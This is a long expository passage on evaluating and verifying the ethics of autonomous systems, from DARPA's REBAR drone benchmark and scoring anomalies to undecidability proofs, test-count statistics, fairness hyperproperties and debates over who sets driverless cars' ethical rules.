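The software company Kitware (2024) received $3.9 million to lead a team that included the University of Pennsylvania and the simulation company Duality AI. Kitware planned to break military values into behaviours that a computer could observe, then test a system in hundreds of simulated scenes. REBAR, the Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness, appeared in May 2026 and follows that plan. It is meant to help users judge whether a system is fit for a particular task.

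REBAR's criteria form a tree. The five principles divide into 43 attributes, the attributes into 121 behaviours, and the behaviours into 135 observables, which a program can read from the record of a simulation. In DARPA's illustration of the upper levels, the principle "responsible" includes the attribute "exercise care", which includes the behaviour of taking due care in the situation. An observable for that behaviour might be the distance between a marked target and the nearest civilian.

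At the lowest level, if each of the 121 behaviours has at least one observable of its own, only 14 observables are left over, so at least 107 behaviours depend on a single measurement. A phrase like "due care" covers much more than one distance or one yes-or-no reading can capture. The benchmark therefore loses meaning more than a hundred times in the same way that the rule writers for the dressing robot did when they reduced autonomy to assent.

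Language models help rate how ethically difficult each scene is, explain the rating, and generate large numbers of test scenes. The drone then runs through the scenes in a photorealistic simulator. REBAR gives each attribute a readiness score and a separate figure called confidence.

### A failure that raises the score

The REBAR team illustrates the scoring with two runs:

| | Observables that succeed | Score | Confidence |
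|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | All | 30 | 100% |
| Run 2 | All but one | 50 | 67% |
| Average | | 40 | 83% |

The drone's score rose by 20 points in run 2, even though it made a mistake. Its averages over the two runs are (30 + 50) / 2 = 40 points and (100% + 67%) / 2 ≈ 83%. A drone that repeated the faultless first run would average 30 points, so a ranking by score alone would place it below the drone that made a mistake.

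A failure can raise a score that counts only successes. Suppose three observables have difficulty ratings of 30, 50 and 70, and the score is the lowest rating among those that succeed. If all three succeed, the score is 30, but if the easiest one fails, the score rises to 50. Counting the failure as zero would prevent this.

The mistake shows up in the confidence figure. This is a success rate, not a statistical margin of error, so a drone that succeeds in its only run has a confidence of 100%. It makes sense to keep confidence separate from the score, because a drone that always succeeds in easy scenes and one that sometimes succeeds in hard scenes could receive the same combined number, although they would be safe to use in very different places. Combining the figures also wouldn't necessarily fix the ranking. Multiplying them gives 30 for run 1 and about 33 for run 2, so the run with the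 mistake still ranks higher.

For a prohibition, the confidence score is more useful than the difficulty score. A user who wants a drone to leave civilians alone needs to know how often it does so, and a high difficulty score can't make up for frequent failures. The user could set a minimum confidence for each prohibition and reject any drone that falls below it, which would make that part of the benchmark a hard constraint.

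The worked example also departs from REBAR's stated formula by counting observables instead of successful child nodes, the branches directly below a point in the tree. Suppose an attribute has two behaviours, one with a single observable and the other with two, and one of the second behaviour's observables fails. Counting observables gives 2/3, or 67%. Counting behaviours gives 1/2 if a behaviour succeeds only when all its observables do, or 3/4 if it earns partial credit. With a 70% minimum, the same drone could pass or fail depending on the counting method.

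### Recognition without restraint

The experiment used 215 simulated configurations at 12 levels of ethical difficulty. The team varied factors such as the number of civilians and how close they were. The drone received a rough location and a list of priorities, searched the area, and marked the targets it identified. It searched differently in two runs that differed only in the order of the priorities, so its behaviour responded to what the commander wanted.

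The team reported results for five of REBAR's 43 attributes:

| Attribute | Result |
|---|---|
| Classifying civilians and their vehicles | Good |
| Classifying enemy personnel and vehicles | Good |
| Detecting objects in general | Good |
| Accomplishing the mission | Good |
| Not marking targets near civilians | Low confidence, even in easy scenes |

This is the clearest measured gap between technical and ethical performance in any of the cases so far. The drone marked targets close to civilians even though it could recognise civilians. The conditions the team lists for acting on a target include a confident detection, observations from several viewpoints and a consistent label from one frame to the next. These all concern what the target is rather than who is near it, so the drone may have had no rule against marking targets close to civilians.

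If so, something like Arkin's governor could fix this fault. The recognition that Arkin and colleagues had to assume is good enough, at least in this simulator, to support a ban on marking targets near civilians. The team would have to test the repaired drone on new scenes, because a rule written to pass one benchmark might fail where civilians are partly hidden or moving towards the target.

A single total would have made the gap easy to miss. If the drone had a confidence of 95% on four attributes and 15% on restraint, the average would be 79%, which could suggest that it needs only a little more work. The REBAR team reported the attributes separately and concluded that the drone should not operate where civilians are likely to be present. That recommendation, which is based entirely on the confidence figure, is more useful to a commander than any overall score.

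### Bad weather as an ethical difficulty

The difficulty ratings are harder to defend. In REBAR's worked table, the rating of a scene depends on rain, fog, daylight and the drone's altitude, which measure how hard it is to see. Poor visibility matters ethically because it makes a mistake about a person more likely. But a scene on a clear afternoon, when the drone has an excellent view of a target and of the family next to it, would count as easy by these four factors, even though it may require the hardest decision.

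The results suggest the same thing. If the drone fails at restraint in scenes with low difficulty ratings, then it is very bad at restraint, the ratings leave out what made those scenes hard, or both. DARPA's call had suggested better sources of difficulty, including civilians next to a target, enemy deception, and rules that change during a mission.

Another problem is that a scene's difficulty is set by its lowest-rated factor. In the team's example, a scene with rain at level 1 and fog at level 2 has a difficulty of 20 because rain has the lowest rating. Swapping the two levels also gives 20, this time because of the fog. Thickening the fog therefore can't raise the difficulty rating as long as the rain stays at level 1. The rule is cautious in that a drone gets credit for a hard scene only if every factor is hard. But it misdescribes the scene, because dense fog impairs a drone's vision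 even without rain.

The REBAR team acknowledges other limitations. Building the tree of criteria and the programs that read the simulation records takes a lot of work by people who understand both AI and the field where the system will operate. Generative AI might do some of this work, but keeping its output factual remains difficult. Simulation also can't measure some properties of the hardware, such as whether the drone's kill switch works reliably or whether the drone resists physical tampering. The kill switch is a serious omission because DARPA listed the ability to shut down a misbehaving system among the behaviours under its principles.

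### A search for the most revealing scenes

Testing hundreds of scenes takes a lot of resources, and most may reveal little. Saab and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hold another of the ASIMOV contracts, and researchers from both have worked on better ways to choose scenes. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates measurable outcomes from people's judgements of them. One statistical model predicts what will happen in a scene, such as how much damage a fire will do. Another predicts which outcomes a particular group of people would prefer.

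The second model learns from comparisons. A language model, GPT-4o, reads a description of the group's priorities and the measured outcomes of two scenes, then picks one. SEED-SET chooses its next scenes by adding three quantities:

value of a test = expected information about outcomes + expected information about preferences + expected preference score

The first two terms send the search into unfamiliar territory, and the third sends it towards scenes that match what the group asked for.

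One of the test systems is a firefighting drone that must decide whether to keep searching or spray a chemical retardant. Thirty numbers describe each scene, but only nine affect the outcome, so SEED-SET's search for test cases also has to handle irrelevant variables. The language model was instructed to favour scenes with high chemical damage and a high risk of the fire spreading, so a high preference score indicates a worrying scene rather than a good result. Across its experiments, SEED-SET found up to twice as many of the best test cases as the methods it was compared with.

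Parashar and colleagues measured this success with scoring functions that they wrote by hand to imitate the language model's preferences, and these functions can differ from the instructions they gave it. For a power grid, they told the model to put service to neglected areas first and cost second, but scored each design as service minus half its cost. Suppose design A scores 0.8 for service and 0.6 for cost, while design B scores 0.7 and 0.2. A strict reading of the instructions ranks A higher, but the formula ranks B higher, by 0.6 to 0.5. The team checked the formula against a ranking built from the language model's own choices and found that the trends roughly matched.

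In MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems*, Chuchu Fan, the paper's senior author, said that rules and guardrails can prevent only what their designers imagine, and that the team wanted to discover "unknown unknowns". SEED-SET can find a scene that nobody thought of, but it needs a complete list of the measurable outcomes before it starts. If the list omits the drone's effect on people's privacy, the search will not uncover a privacy problem. The method also does not assess whether the group's ethical criteria are right. Its developers still have to run a user study to see whether the scenes help people make decisions.

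Space Daily reports that another contractor, CoVar, intends to build a "mathematics of ethics" to calculate how ethically challenging each scene is. CoVar would build it from knowledge graphs, which represent a scene as a network of linked facts.

### Three sets of weights and two rankings

UNSW's contract covers a project on the ethical readiness of particular weapon systems. ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* reports that UNSW runs the project with Arizona State University. Any benchmark with a single total requires a decision about how much each ethical attribute should count. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, UNSW researchers Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), funded by the US Defense Department, tried to calculate these weights from simulation data so that nobody has to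 supply them during testing.

Their invented example rates an autonomous system in two scenarios. Scenario 1 scores 15 for force protection, meaning the military advantage of acting, and 4 for proportionality, meaning whether the force would be in proportion to its purpose. Scenario 2 scores 8 and 10. Three ways of calculating the weights give these totals:

| Basis of the weights | Force protection | Proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
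|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the variances | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Disagreement with an expert | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Comparison with the other attribute | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |

The higher total marks the scenario in which it is more favourable to use the system, and the answer changes with the method. If w is the weight on force protection, Scenario 1 comes first when

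15w + 4(1 − w) > 8w + 10(1 − w)

which means w > 6/13, or about 0.46. Two of the methods fall just above that line.

None of the three weights measures how much an attribute matters morally. The expert method gives an attribute more weight when its variation in the simulation differs from an expert's forecast, so proportionality would get zero weight if the expert forecast its variation perfectly. The comparison method takes each attribute's entropy and subtracts one minus the other attribute's entropy. With only two attributes, both results equal the sum of the entropies minus one, so the two attributes always get equal weight.

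The entropy method seems to reverse the intended weighting. Akay and colleagues want to give less weight to an attribute whose results vary equally in every scenario, because it does little to distinguish the scenarios. But entropy is highest when the variances are equal, so the formula gives such an attribute more weight. Using one minus the entropy, with entropy scaled to a maximum of 1, would give weights of about 0.38 and 0.62 and rank Scenario 2 first.

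Akay and colleagues reason that if casualties are high in every scenario, they vary little and should get less weight. That makes sense for telling scenarios apart, but even with a corrected formula, it would hide the possibility that all of them are unacceptable. A fixed limit on casualties, applied before any weighting, would prevent this. Akay and colleagues leave the final decision to a human commander, who chooses from a few options that the simulation returns, but the weights help determine those options.

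## What proofs and tests can establish

The rehabilitation robot's software passed 750 tests, a model checker checked every choice available to the consequence engine, and REBAR scored a drone separately on recognition and restraint. All three could be called verification, but they support different claims.

### Four meanings of "verified"

A manufacturer that calls its robot's ethics "verified" may mean any of four things:

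| Claim | Main methods | Example of a fault they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The rules are consistent | Automatic search for conflicts | A consistent rule that still wrongs somebody |
| A model of the robot obeys the rules | Model checking, theorem proving | A person who turns, when the model has her walking straight on |
| The physical robot matches the model | Simulation, physical trials, runtime monitoring | A situation that nobody tried |
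| The rules are the right ones | Discussion with the people affected, worked scenarios | An objection from someone whom nobody asked |

A robot can pass the first three and fail the last. Suppose the old man's robot has a rule to tell his daughter whenever he misses a tablet. The rule conflicts with no other rule, the model obeys it, and the real robot sends every message on time, but the old man never agreed to the rule.

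Proofs and tests can't settle whether the rules are right because they compare things somebody has already specified: rules with other rules, a model with the rules, or a robot with its model. To check the rules in the same way, an engineer would need a written statement of what people are owed, but that statement would be another set of rules that needed checking. *Formal Raising* (2026) makes this limit explicit when it says that verification can establish that an agent selects the most ethical plan "according to a specified policy". It also describes newer logics that combine obligation, permission and prohibition with time. Engineers can use these to write more kinds of rule, but still have to decide which rules to write.

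### No checker works for every robot

Mathematics also limits when we can prove that a program obeys its rules. *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021) proves that no general procedure can tell, for every robot, whether it will keep a given rule, even if the robot's program can be read.

The first proof in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) relies on the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. The paper goes through the classic argument that no program can decide this correctly in every case. If a program H could, then somebody could write a program D that takes another program's text, uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as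 input, and does the opposite. D runs for ever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, H is wrong whichever result it outputs, so H can't exist.

To apply this to a robot, start with one that always stays out of a closed bedroom. After each cycle of sensing, planning and acting, have it also run 100 steps of some unrelated program M. If M ever stops, the robot switches to software that ignores closed doors. Then

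the robot always keeps the rule ⟺ M never stops

A checker that could decide the left side for every robot could also decide the right side for every program M, which is impossible.

Even if software is required to finish quickly, a robot can't always determine whether it is safe. In Englert and colleagues' example, an engineer who may be a saboteur delivers the software for a railway switch, along with its source code. A robot guard must detain her if the software could ever send a trolley towards workers on the track. She truthfully promises that the software always finishes in a time proportional to the length of its input. But the software could run another program, M, for as many steps as its input has bits, and direct the trolley at the workers only if M stops within that time. If M stops after 5,000 steps, only inputs of at least 5,000 bits would send the trolley towards the workers.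 No guard that follows a fixed procedure can always tell whether any input is long enough to do this.

Both papers present their results as limits on machine ethics, but the first proof also applies to performance bounds. If the robot instead switches, when M stops, to software that breaks a speed limit, then no general checker for speed limits can exist either. Engineers still routinely certify speed limits, because they need to check only the machine they have built.

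### How engineers avoid the impossibility result

One way is to use a finite model. The bedroom proof assumes a robot with unlimited memory, since M may need more and more storage as it runs. A model with eight states, like that of the simple home robot earlier, can't provide this storage, and a model checker can search all eight states. Finite models can still be far too big to search. One that tracks 300 independent yes-or-no facts has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states.

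Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann have a second argument, for robots with limited memory. In it, a robot is about to advise another robot that faces a moral choice. The first robot runs the checker on itself to predict whether its advice will be ethical, then gives the opposite kind of advice, making the prediction wrong. This works only if the checker is small enough to run on the robot. The argument therefore doesn't rule out an exhaustive search, which usually needs much more memory than the robot has.

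They conclude that observers can't rely on an ethical governor. That seems too strong for a governor like Arkin's, which examines an action after the controller has proposed it. It only has to decide whether that action breaks a rule, which may be easy for a rule such as "do not fire near a cultural landmark". It doesn't have to predict what the program will do, and the controller can't change its proposal after the check.

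Another way to get a guarantee is to restrict how programs are built. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard of behaviour. They propose building systems from a finite set of operations that have already been proven, so that the way a system is built guarantees its behaviour. They would also require the system to stop after a finite number of steps. This approach suits a small ethical layer better than the large learned models that read robot constitutions, because those models are not built from proven parts.

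A regulator can also refuse any robot that comes without a proof. This doesn't require the impossible checker, which would have to give a correct yes or no for every program, because the regulator can treat "don't know" as no. Englert and colleagues recommend a similar rule, under which the producer must supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. Such a proof may be hard to find, but checking it is routine. Some harmless robots would be refused, which is reasonable for robots that carry weapons but less obviously so for robots that call for help when a person falls.

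Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the undecidable cases may be rare and artificial. They also worry that a government could excuse a robot's crime as a provably unavoidable exception. The theorem wouldn't support that excuse. It shows that no single method works for all programs, but whoever deployed the robot could still have chosen a program with a proof.

### From the model to the machine

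*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (June 2026), the report of a 30-person workshop held two years earlier, describes verification in practice and discusses 11 case studies, from hospital triage to nuclear inspection. The clearest successes it identifies are in closed factories and warehouses, where engineers can control the surroundings and the tasks.

A proof about a model can leave questions about the physical system unanswered. In one case study, a spacecraft has to grasp a piece of debris with a robotic arm and pull it in without a collision. The engineers wrote 20 requirements, including where to grip and how hard. They proved some properties of the software before it ran and added monitors to check others during operation. The monitors detected faults that the team had introduced on purpose. But on a physical testbed, some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation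 conflicted with the limits of the hardware.

The report calls this the "reality gap". Engineers can narrow it by using several methods on the same robot. In another case study, a robot hands a table leg to a person once her gaze, hand position and grip are right. The team used formal verification, simulated tests and physical experiments. They used results from one method to correct the models and requirements for another.

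Researchers have no settled way to combine results from proofs and tests. A model checker might prove that the robot never lets go before the person is holding the leg, while a physical trial records whether pressure on a sensor passed a threshold. The trial may not test the property that was proved, because a person who brushes against the leg could trigger the sensor without holding it. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists how to combine such results as an open question, along with whether different methods deserve different levels of confidence.

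Perception is especially hard to verify. A car that mistakes a give-way sign for a stop sign loses a few seconds, but one that mistakes it for a 30 mph sign may cause a crash, so the number of errors is a poor measure of the danger. Researchers have made progress in proving properties of individual neural networks but have not worked out how to turn those proofs into guarantees about a whole robot. The report puts shared benchmarks and standard terminology within the next ten years, and systems that verify themselves more than 20 years away.

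### What a run of passes is worth

The workshop's participants also asked how many tests are enough. Statistics gives a partial answer. If a robot fails a randomly chosen test with probability p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on its failure rate is the value of p for which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

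The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded. The approximation is poor for very small n, so the first two rows below use the exact formula. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also gives the figure for 20 trials.

| Tests passed, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 750 | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

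REBAR's 100% confidence after a single successful run is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. The rehabilitation robot's 750 passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.4%, or one case in 250. At that rate, software that handled 50 cases a day would choose the wrong response about once every five days.

Three million tests may be easy or impossible, depending on what the robot has to do. At 76 ms each, the rehabilitation robot's software could complete them in under three days. Physical trials are much slower. A team staging a fall every five minutes, day and night, would need more than 28 years. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million tests.

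RAND, an American research organisation, did the same calculation for cars. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in a year, and 32,719 people died in crashes, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An automated car would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that the 95% figure means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It is not the probability that the robot meets the limit, which also depends on how good the robot was likely to be before the tests.

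Zhao and colleagues offer a cautious way to include such prior evidence. Suppose a proof about the robot's safety layer makes an assessor 90% confident that the failure rate is at most one in ten million. The assessor wants to be 95% confident that it is no more than one in a million. The method assumes the least favourable case that fits these beliefs: a 90% chance that the rate is exactly one in ten million, and a 10% chance that it is just above one in a million. After n passes, the assessor needs

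(0.9 / 0.1) × e^(0.0000009n) ≥ 0.95 / 0.05

This gives n ≈ 830,000, instead of three million. An assessor who started at 50% would need about 3.3 million. A proof can therefore replace a lot of testing, but only if the assessor has good reason to think it applies to the real robot.

### Tests that resemble one another

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, warns that jobs within one run are not independent, because each job starts from the state that earlier jobs left behind. Suppose a team takes a robot to 15 homes and gives it 50 tasks in each. If the robot passes all 750, the rule appears to give a limit of 0.4%. But if success in a home depends mostly on its layout and lighting, the team has only about 15 independent results, and the limit is 18%.

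The tests must also resemble the situations that the robot will meet. Suppose a fall and a smoke alarm coincide in one case in 10,000, and the robot always responds wrongly when they do. It would still have a 93% chance of passing all 750 random tests. The 0.4% limit would be correct as an average over all cases, even though the robot would fail everyone who fell while a smoke alarm was sounding.

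Moving the robot to a new environment or updating its software can change the rate again. Zhao and colleagues call for a new calculation in either case, along with an argument for how much of the old evidence still applies. For an ethical bound, a household with different ideas about privacy may count as a new environment, even if its rooms produce the same sensor readings.

### Treating two patients alike

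An average also doesn't show whether the failures keep affecting the same people. Checking this requires different monitoring than most conventional bounds do.

Engineers call the record of one run a trace. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a standard notation for requirements on a trace, in which G means "at every step". A speed limit becomes

G (speed ≤ 0.5 m/s)

A monitor can check a speed limit during a single run and report a breach as soon as the robot goes too fast. It can check many ethical bounds the same way, including the rule about the bedroom door, but not the requirement to treat people alike.

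Suppose a robot in a rehabilitation centre must alert a nurse within five minutes when a patient feels dizzy. Two patients report the same symptoms on different days, and their readings match:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks the staff's language | Yes | No |
| Nurse alerted after | 1 minute | 4.5 minutes |
| Within five minutes | Yes | Yes |

The centre also has a fairness rule. For any two runs π and π′ in which the patients have the same need, the delays t must be within a minute of each other:

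|t(π) − t(π′)| ≤ 1 minute

The delays differ by 3.5 minutes, so the robot has broken the rule, although neither run is wrong on its own. A monitor that checks each run separately can't detect this. If it accepts both runs, it misses the breach. If it rejects B's run because 4.5 minutes is too long, it would also wrongly reject the same run in a centre that treats patients alike because everybody waits 4.5 minutes.

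A requirement of this kind is called a hyperproperty. It classifies sets of runs as acceptable or unacceptable, whereas an ordinary trace property classifies individual runs. Here the sets containing only A's run or only B's run are acceptable, but the set containing both is not.

Some conventional bounds are hyperproperties too, such as a bound on average response time, which depends on many runs. A monitor can check an average by keeping a count and a running total, but comparing people may require it to keep much more. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) explains that a monitor may have to store runs it has already examined, because each new run may conflict with an old one. The number of pairs also grows quickly, reaching 19,900 after 200 sessions.

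In a care robot, that log would hold health data that a privacy rule might require the robot to delete. The monitor can check the two-patient rule using only the shortest and longest delay for each kind of need, so it could discard the patients' records, but an investigator would then no longer be able to find out who had waited.

Even a complete log can't confirm that the robot is fair. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) points out that a monitor can never determine whether it has observed every possible run, so it can detect a breach but can't establish compliance. For some requirements, it can't detect a breach either. For example, a rule might require that for every patient who waits, another with the same need but from a different language group waits equally long. If no such patient has appeared yet, the monitor can't report a breach, because one may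 still arrive.

Engineers can partly overcome this by creating the missing run. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) distinguishes monitoring runs one after another from monitoring a fixed number side by side. A tester could do the latter with two copies of the robot's software, giving them identical readings but different patient languages, and compare the delays. The tester would then find the unequal treatment before a real patient B arrived, if they thought to vary the language.

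Enforcing the fairness rule is harder than monitoring it. If the robot alerts a nurse after one minute for A, it must alert one within two minutes for B, even if B falls ill on a much busier day. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (2022) treats this as a game in which the enforcer has to choose each response so that it can still satisfy the rule whatever happens in later sessions. Switching the robot off would not solve the problem, because B would then get no alert.

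A designer could avoid comparing runs by giving every patient the same narrow window for the alert. If the robot always sends the alert within one minute, any two delays are within a minute of each other, and a monitor can check each run separately. The centre would need a system that is always that fast. A window between the fourth and fifth minutes would be just as fair by this rule, but worse for A and hardly better for B.

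The rule also depends on what counts as the same need. Perhaps the robot took longer because it was looking for a nurse who spoke B's language, and B would rather wait for one. If the centre counts the need for an interpreter as a relevant difference, the two patients have different needs and the robot has not broken the rule. The monitor can apply either definition, but someone at the centre has to choose one, preferably after asking patients like B.

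## Who should set the bounds

Before a robot can keep an ethical bound, somebody has to make many choices, such as whether an interpreter counts as part of a patient's need. In earlier cases, the researchers who programmed the rehabilitation robot decided that 26°C was too warm, and ISO decided that a robot arm may press on a worker until the pressure starts to hurt. Having to make such a choice doesn't give anyone the right to make it, and many groups have some claim to that right, from the company that builds the robot to the parliament that regulates it.

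### Developers and their customers

Developers know what a robot can sense and do, and they can correct a bad rule faster than a committee could. They also can't avoid choosing, because a robot without any ethical rules still has default behaviour. Google DeepMind, for example, generated its own robot constitutions. Makers of automated cars also choose the standards they measure their cars against. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation, one company compares its software with an "ideal human driver" who never gets tired or distracted. This standard is demanding, but the company chose it and could drop it.

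The problem with letting developers set the bounds is that they depend on their customers. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, point out that passengers choose which car to buy or rent. If manufacturers decide how to weigh lives, competition will push them to put passengers ahead of pedestrians.

The law may also treat developers more harshly than drivers. A driver who hits a pedestrian to save her own life can often plead necessity. A developer who programs a car to make the same choice is in no danger, so it is disputed whether the defence covers him. Contissa and colleagues doubt that any legal system would accept code that kills several pedestrians to save one passenger.

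### A knob for the passenger

Their alternative is an "ethical knob" with three settings. In altruistic mode the car puts other people first, in egoistic mode it puts its passengers first, and in impartial mode it counts every life equally. If the passengers are in no danger, the car minimises deaths whatever the setting.

Real crashes involve probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob that turns smoothly. Let x be the weight on the passenger's life and 1 − x the weight on a pedestrian's. If swerving would kill the passenger with probability p, and driving on would kill the pedestrian with probability q, the car swerves when

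x × p < (1 − x) × q

In their example x is 0.6, so the passenger values her own life at one and a half times a stranger's. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.9, the car compares 0.30 with 0.36 and swerves. If q falls to 0.7, it compares 0.30 with 0.28 and drives on, exposing the pedestrian to a 70% chance of death to spare the passenger a 50% chance. An impartial car would still swerve, because the pedestrian's risk is higher.

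The case for the knob is that reasonable people disagree about self-sacrifice and the passenger's own life is at stake. Contissa and colleagues argue that the passenger could plead necessity as a driver can, and they expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings. But the necessity defence normally requires a present danger, and nobody is in danger yet when the passenger sets the knob at home. She also has time to think, so a court might reasonably expect more of her than of a driver with half a second to react.

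### Why individual settings can make everyone less safe

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller had already argued that personal settings of any kind create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by acting selfishly but everyone ends up worse off. Pan (2022) gives the example in *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on their paper. Three people travel in two cars, two in one and one in the other, and each person is equally likely to be in any seat. The cars then meet in a situation where the occupants of one car must die.

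If every car minimises deaths, only the person travelling alone dies. If every car protects its own occupants, the expected number of deaths is 1.5, because one death and two deaths are equally likely.

The risk to one of the three, whom the slides call Johanna, follows if chance decides which car's software controls the outcome:

| Johanna's chance of dying | The others are impartial | The others are selfish |
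|---|---|---|
| Johanna is impartial | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Johanna is selfish | 1/6 | 1/2 |

When everyone is impartial, Johanna dies only if she is travelling alone, which has a probability of 1/3. If she alone switches to the selfish setting, her car saves her in half of those cases, and her risk falls to 1/6. If the others are selfish and she is impartial, she dies whenever she travels alone (1/3) and whenever she shares a car and the other car has control (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3), so her total risk is 2/3. If she is selfish too, she survives whenever her own car has control, so her risk is 1/2.

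Johanna is therefore safer with the selfish setting whatever the others do. The same is true for each of them, so everyone chooses it and faces a risk of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should require every car to minimise harm to all the people affected.

Their argument depends on everyone being equally likely to be in any seat. Someone who always travels alone would die every time under the mandatory rule but only half the time if every car were selfish, so the rule is not in that person's interest. The rule is easier to defend as fair to people who don't know which seat they will have than as beneficial to each of them.

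Pedestrians strengthen the case against the knob because they have no setting, so they can't protect themselves by becoming selfish too. Passengers may not be generous towards them. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, cites a poll in which 64% of people said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves.

A user should therefore have authority over a choice only to the extent that the user bears its consequences. The old man can decide who enters his bedroom and accept a greater risk of lying undiscovered after a fall, but he can't agree on a visitor's behalf that the robot may film her.

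### The people at risk

If consent is what makes a risk acceptable, the people who bear the risk should decide. The UK-RAS Network's *Ethical Issues for Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2019) recommends participatory design, in which the people who will use a machine help design it. This can expose bias and show how the machine affects people's privacy and safety. Participatory design works well for a care home with 40 residents.

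There is no list of everyone who uses a road, so they cannot all be asked to agree on the bounds. If everyone at risk had a veto, one person could stop every car, including those driven by humans. Their interests also conflict, since moving a car away from a cyclist may take it closer to a lorry.

Consultation is the usual substitute, but it collects the views only of people who respond. The Department for Transport received 80 responses when it asked in 2025 how to define safety for automated vehicles. Seven came from vehicle developers or manufacturers, nine from insurers, 11 from safety and road user groups, and none from disability groups. Other respondents asked whether cars would recognise wheelchairs, guide dogs and people who move in unusual ways.

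In April 2026, the Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026) announced an Accessibility Advisory Panel for self-driving passenger services. The panel can give disabled people a regular chance to be heard, but it has no statutory basis and will only advise and help write non-statutory guidance.

Local government can also represent the people on a particular street. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) sets out criteria for consenting to self-driving passenger services, including road danger, congestion, accessibility and passenger safety. techUK, a trade body for technology companies, replied that local consent works best when it aligns with national rules. A car that crosses several boroughs in an hour needs consistent driving rules, but a city can still reasonably decide whether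 it wants more cars.

### Forty million answers

Surveys can reach far more people. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results of the Moral Machine, an online game in which players decided whom a driverless car should kill. Each scene showed two possible outcomes of an unavoidable crash. The victims differed in features such as number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and in whether they were crossing the road legally. More than two million people from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions. They most strongly preferred to save people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of countries that included Japan and Indonesia.

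UK-RAS Network interprets the project as recommending that cars adapt their ethics to local preferences. In a passage that Bracanović quotes, Awad and colleagues more modestly call for a "global conversation" in which people tell companies and policymakers what they prefer.

In surveys published in 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues asked people about cars that could kill one pedestrian or passer-by to save several, or sacrifice their own passenger to save one pedestrian or several. Winfield and Jirotka (2018) report in *Ethical Governance is essential to building Trust in Robotics and AI Systems* that participants approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred cars for themselves that protect their passengers at all costs. Participants also disapproved of a law requiring self-sacrificing cars and would be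 less willing to buy a car under such a law.

### Can preferences justify a rule?

A person can consistently approve of a car and refuse to buy it. In Johanna's table, someone can prefer a world where everyone has an impartial car to one where everyone has a selfish car, and still do best by owning a selfish one. The mandatory rule is meant to restrain the wish for a selfish car, so that wish can't count as an objection to the rule.

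Buyers' preference for selfish cars still matters as evidence of what a rule requiring impartial ones would do. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths a year, selfish automated cars would cause 50 if everyone used them, and impartial ones 48. If the rule leads a fifth of people to keep driving themselves, the total is 0.8 × 48 + 0.2 × 100 = 58.4. The fairer rule would then result in about eight more deaths than the selfish cars. Contissa and colleagues raise the same worry about compulsory impartial settings, and a legislator should take it seriously without treating the buyers' preference as right.

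If 80% of players in the Moral Machine preferred to save an executive over a homeless man, a regulator could conclude that a rule to do so would be popular, but not that the homeless man has a weaker claim to live. The players didn't have to justify the rule to him. They also knew exactly who would die, information a real car would not have.

Bracanović goes further and argues that no democratic procedure can settle such questions, because a majority can be wrong about them, as it can about capital punishment. Here Bracanović confuses being right with having the authority to decide. Parliaments do legislate on capital punishment, and their laws bind people who think them wrong. Unlike a survey, a parliament has to debate its rules in public, face the people who lose by them, and repeal them if enough voters object.

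Surveys are more useful when none of the options wrongs anyone, such as when deciding how much speed to give up for a smoother ride. Discussion can improve the answers. The Department for Transport commissioned six workshops on whether automated cars should match a "careful and competent" human driver. Support was moderate, and people accepted the standard more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's.

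### Germany's ethics commission

An expert commission can test people's preferences against principles and give reasons. The German transport minister appointed one in 2016, and it published 20 rules for automated driving the next year. Several concern unavoidable accidents:

- Protecting human life takes priority over protecting animals and property.
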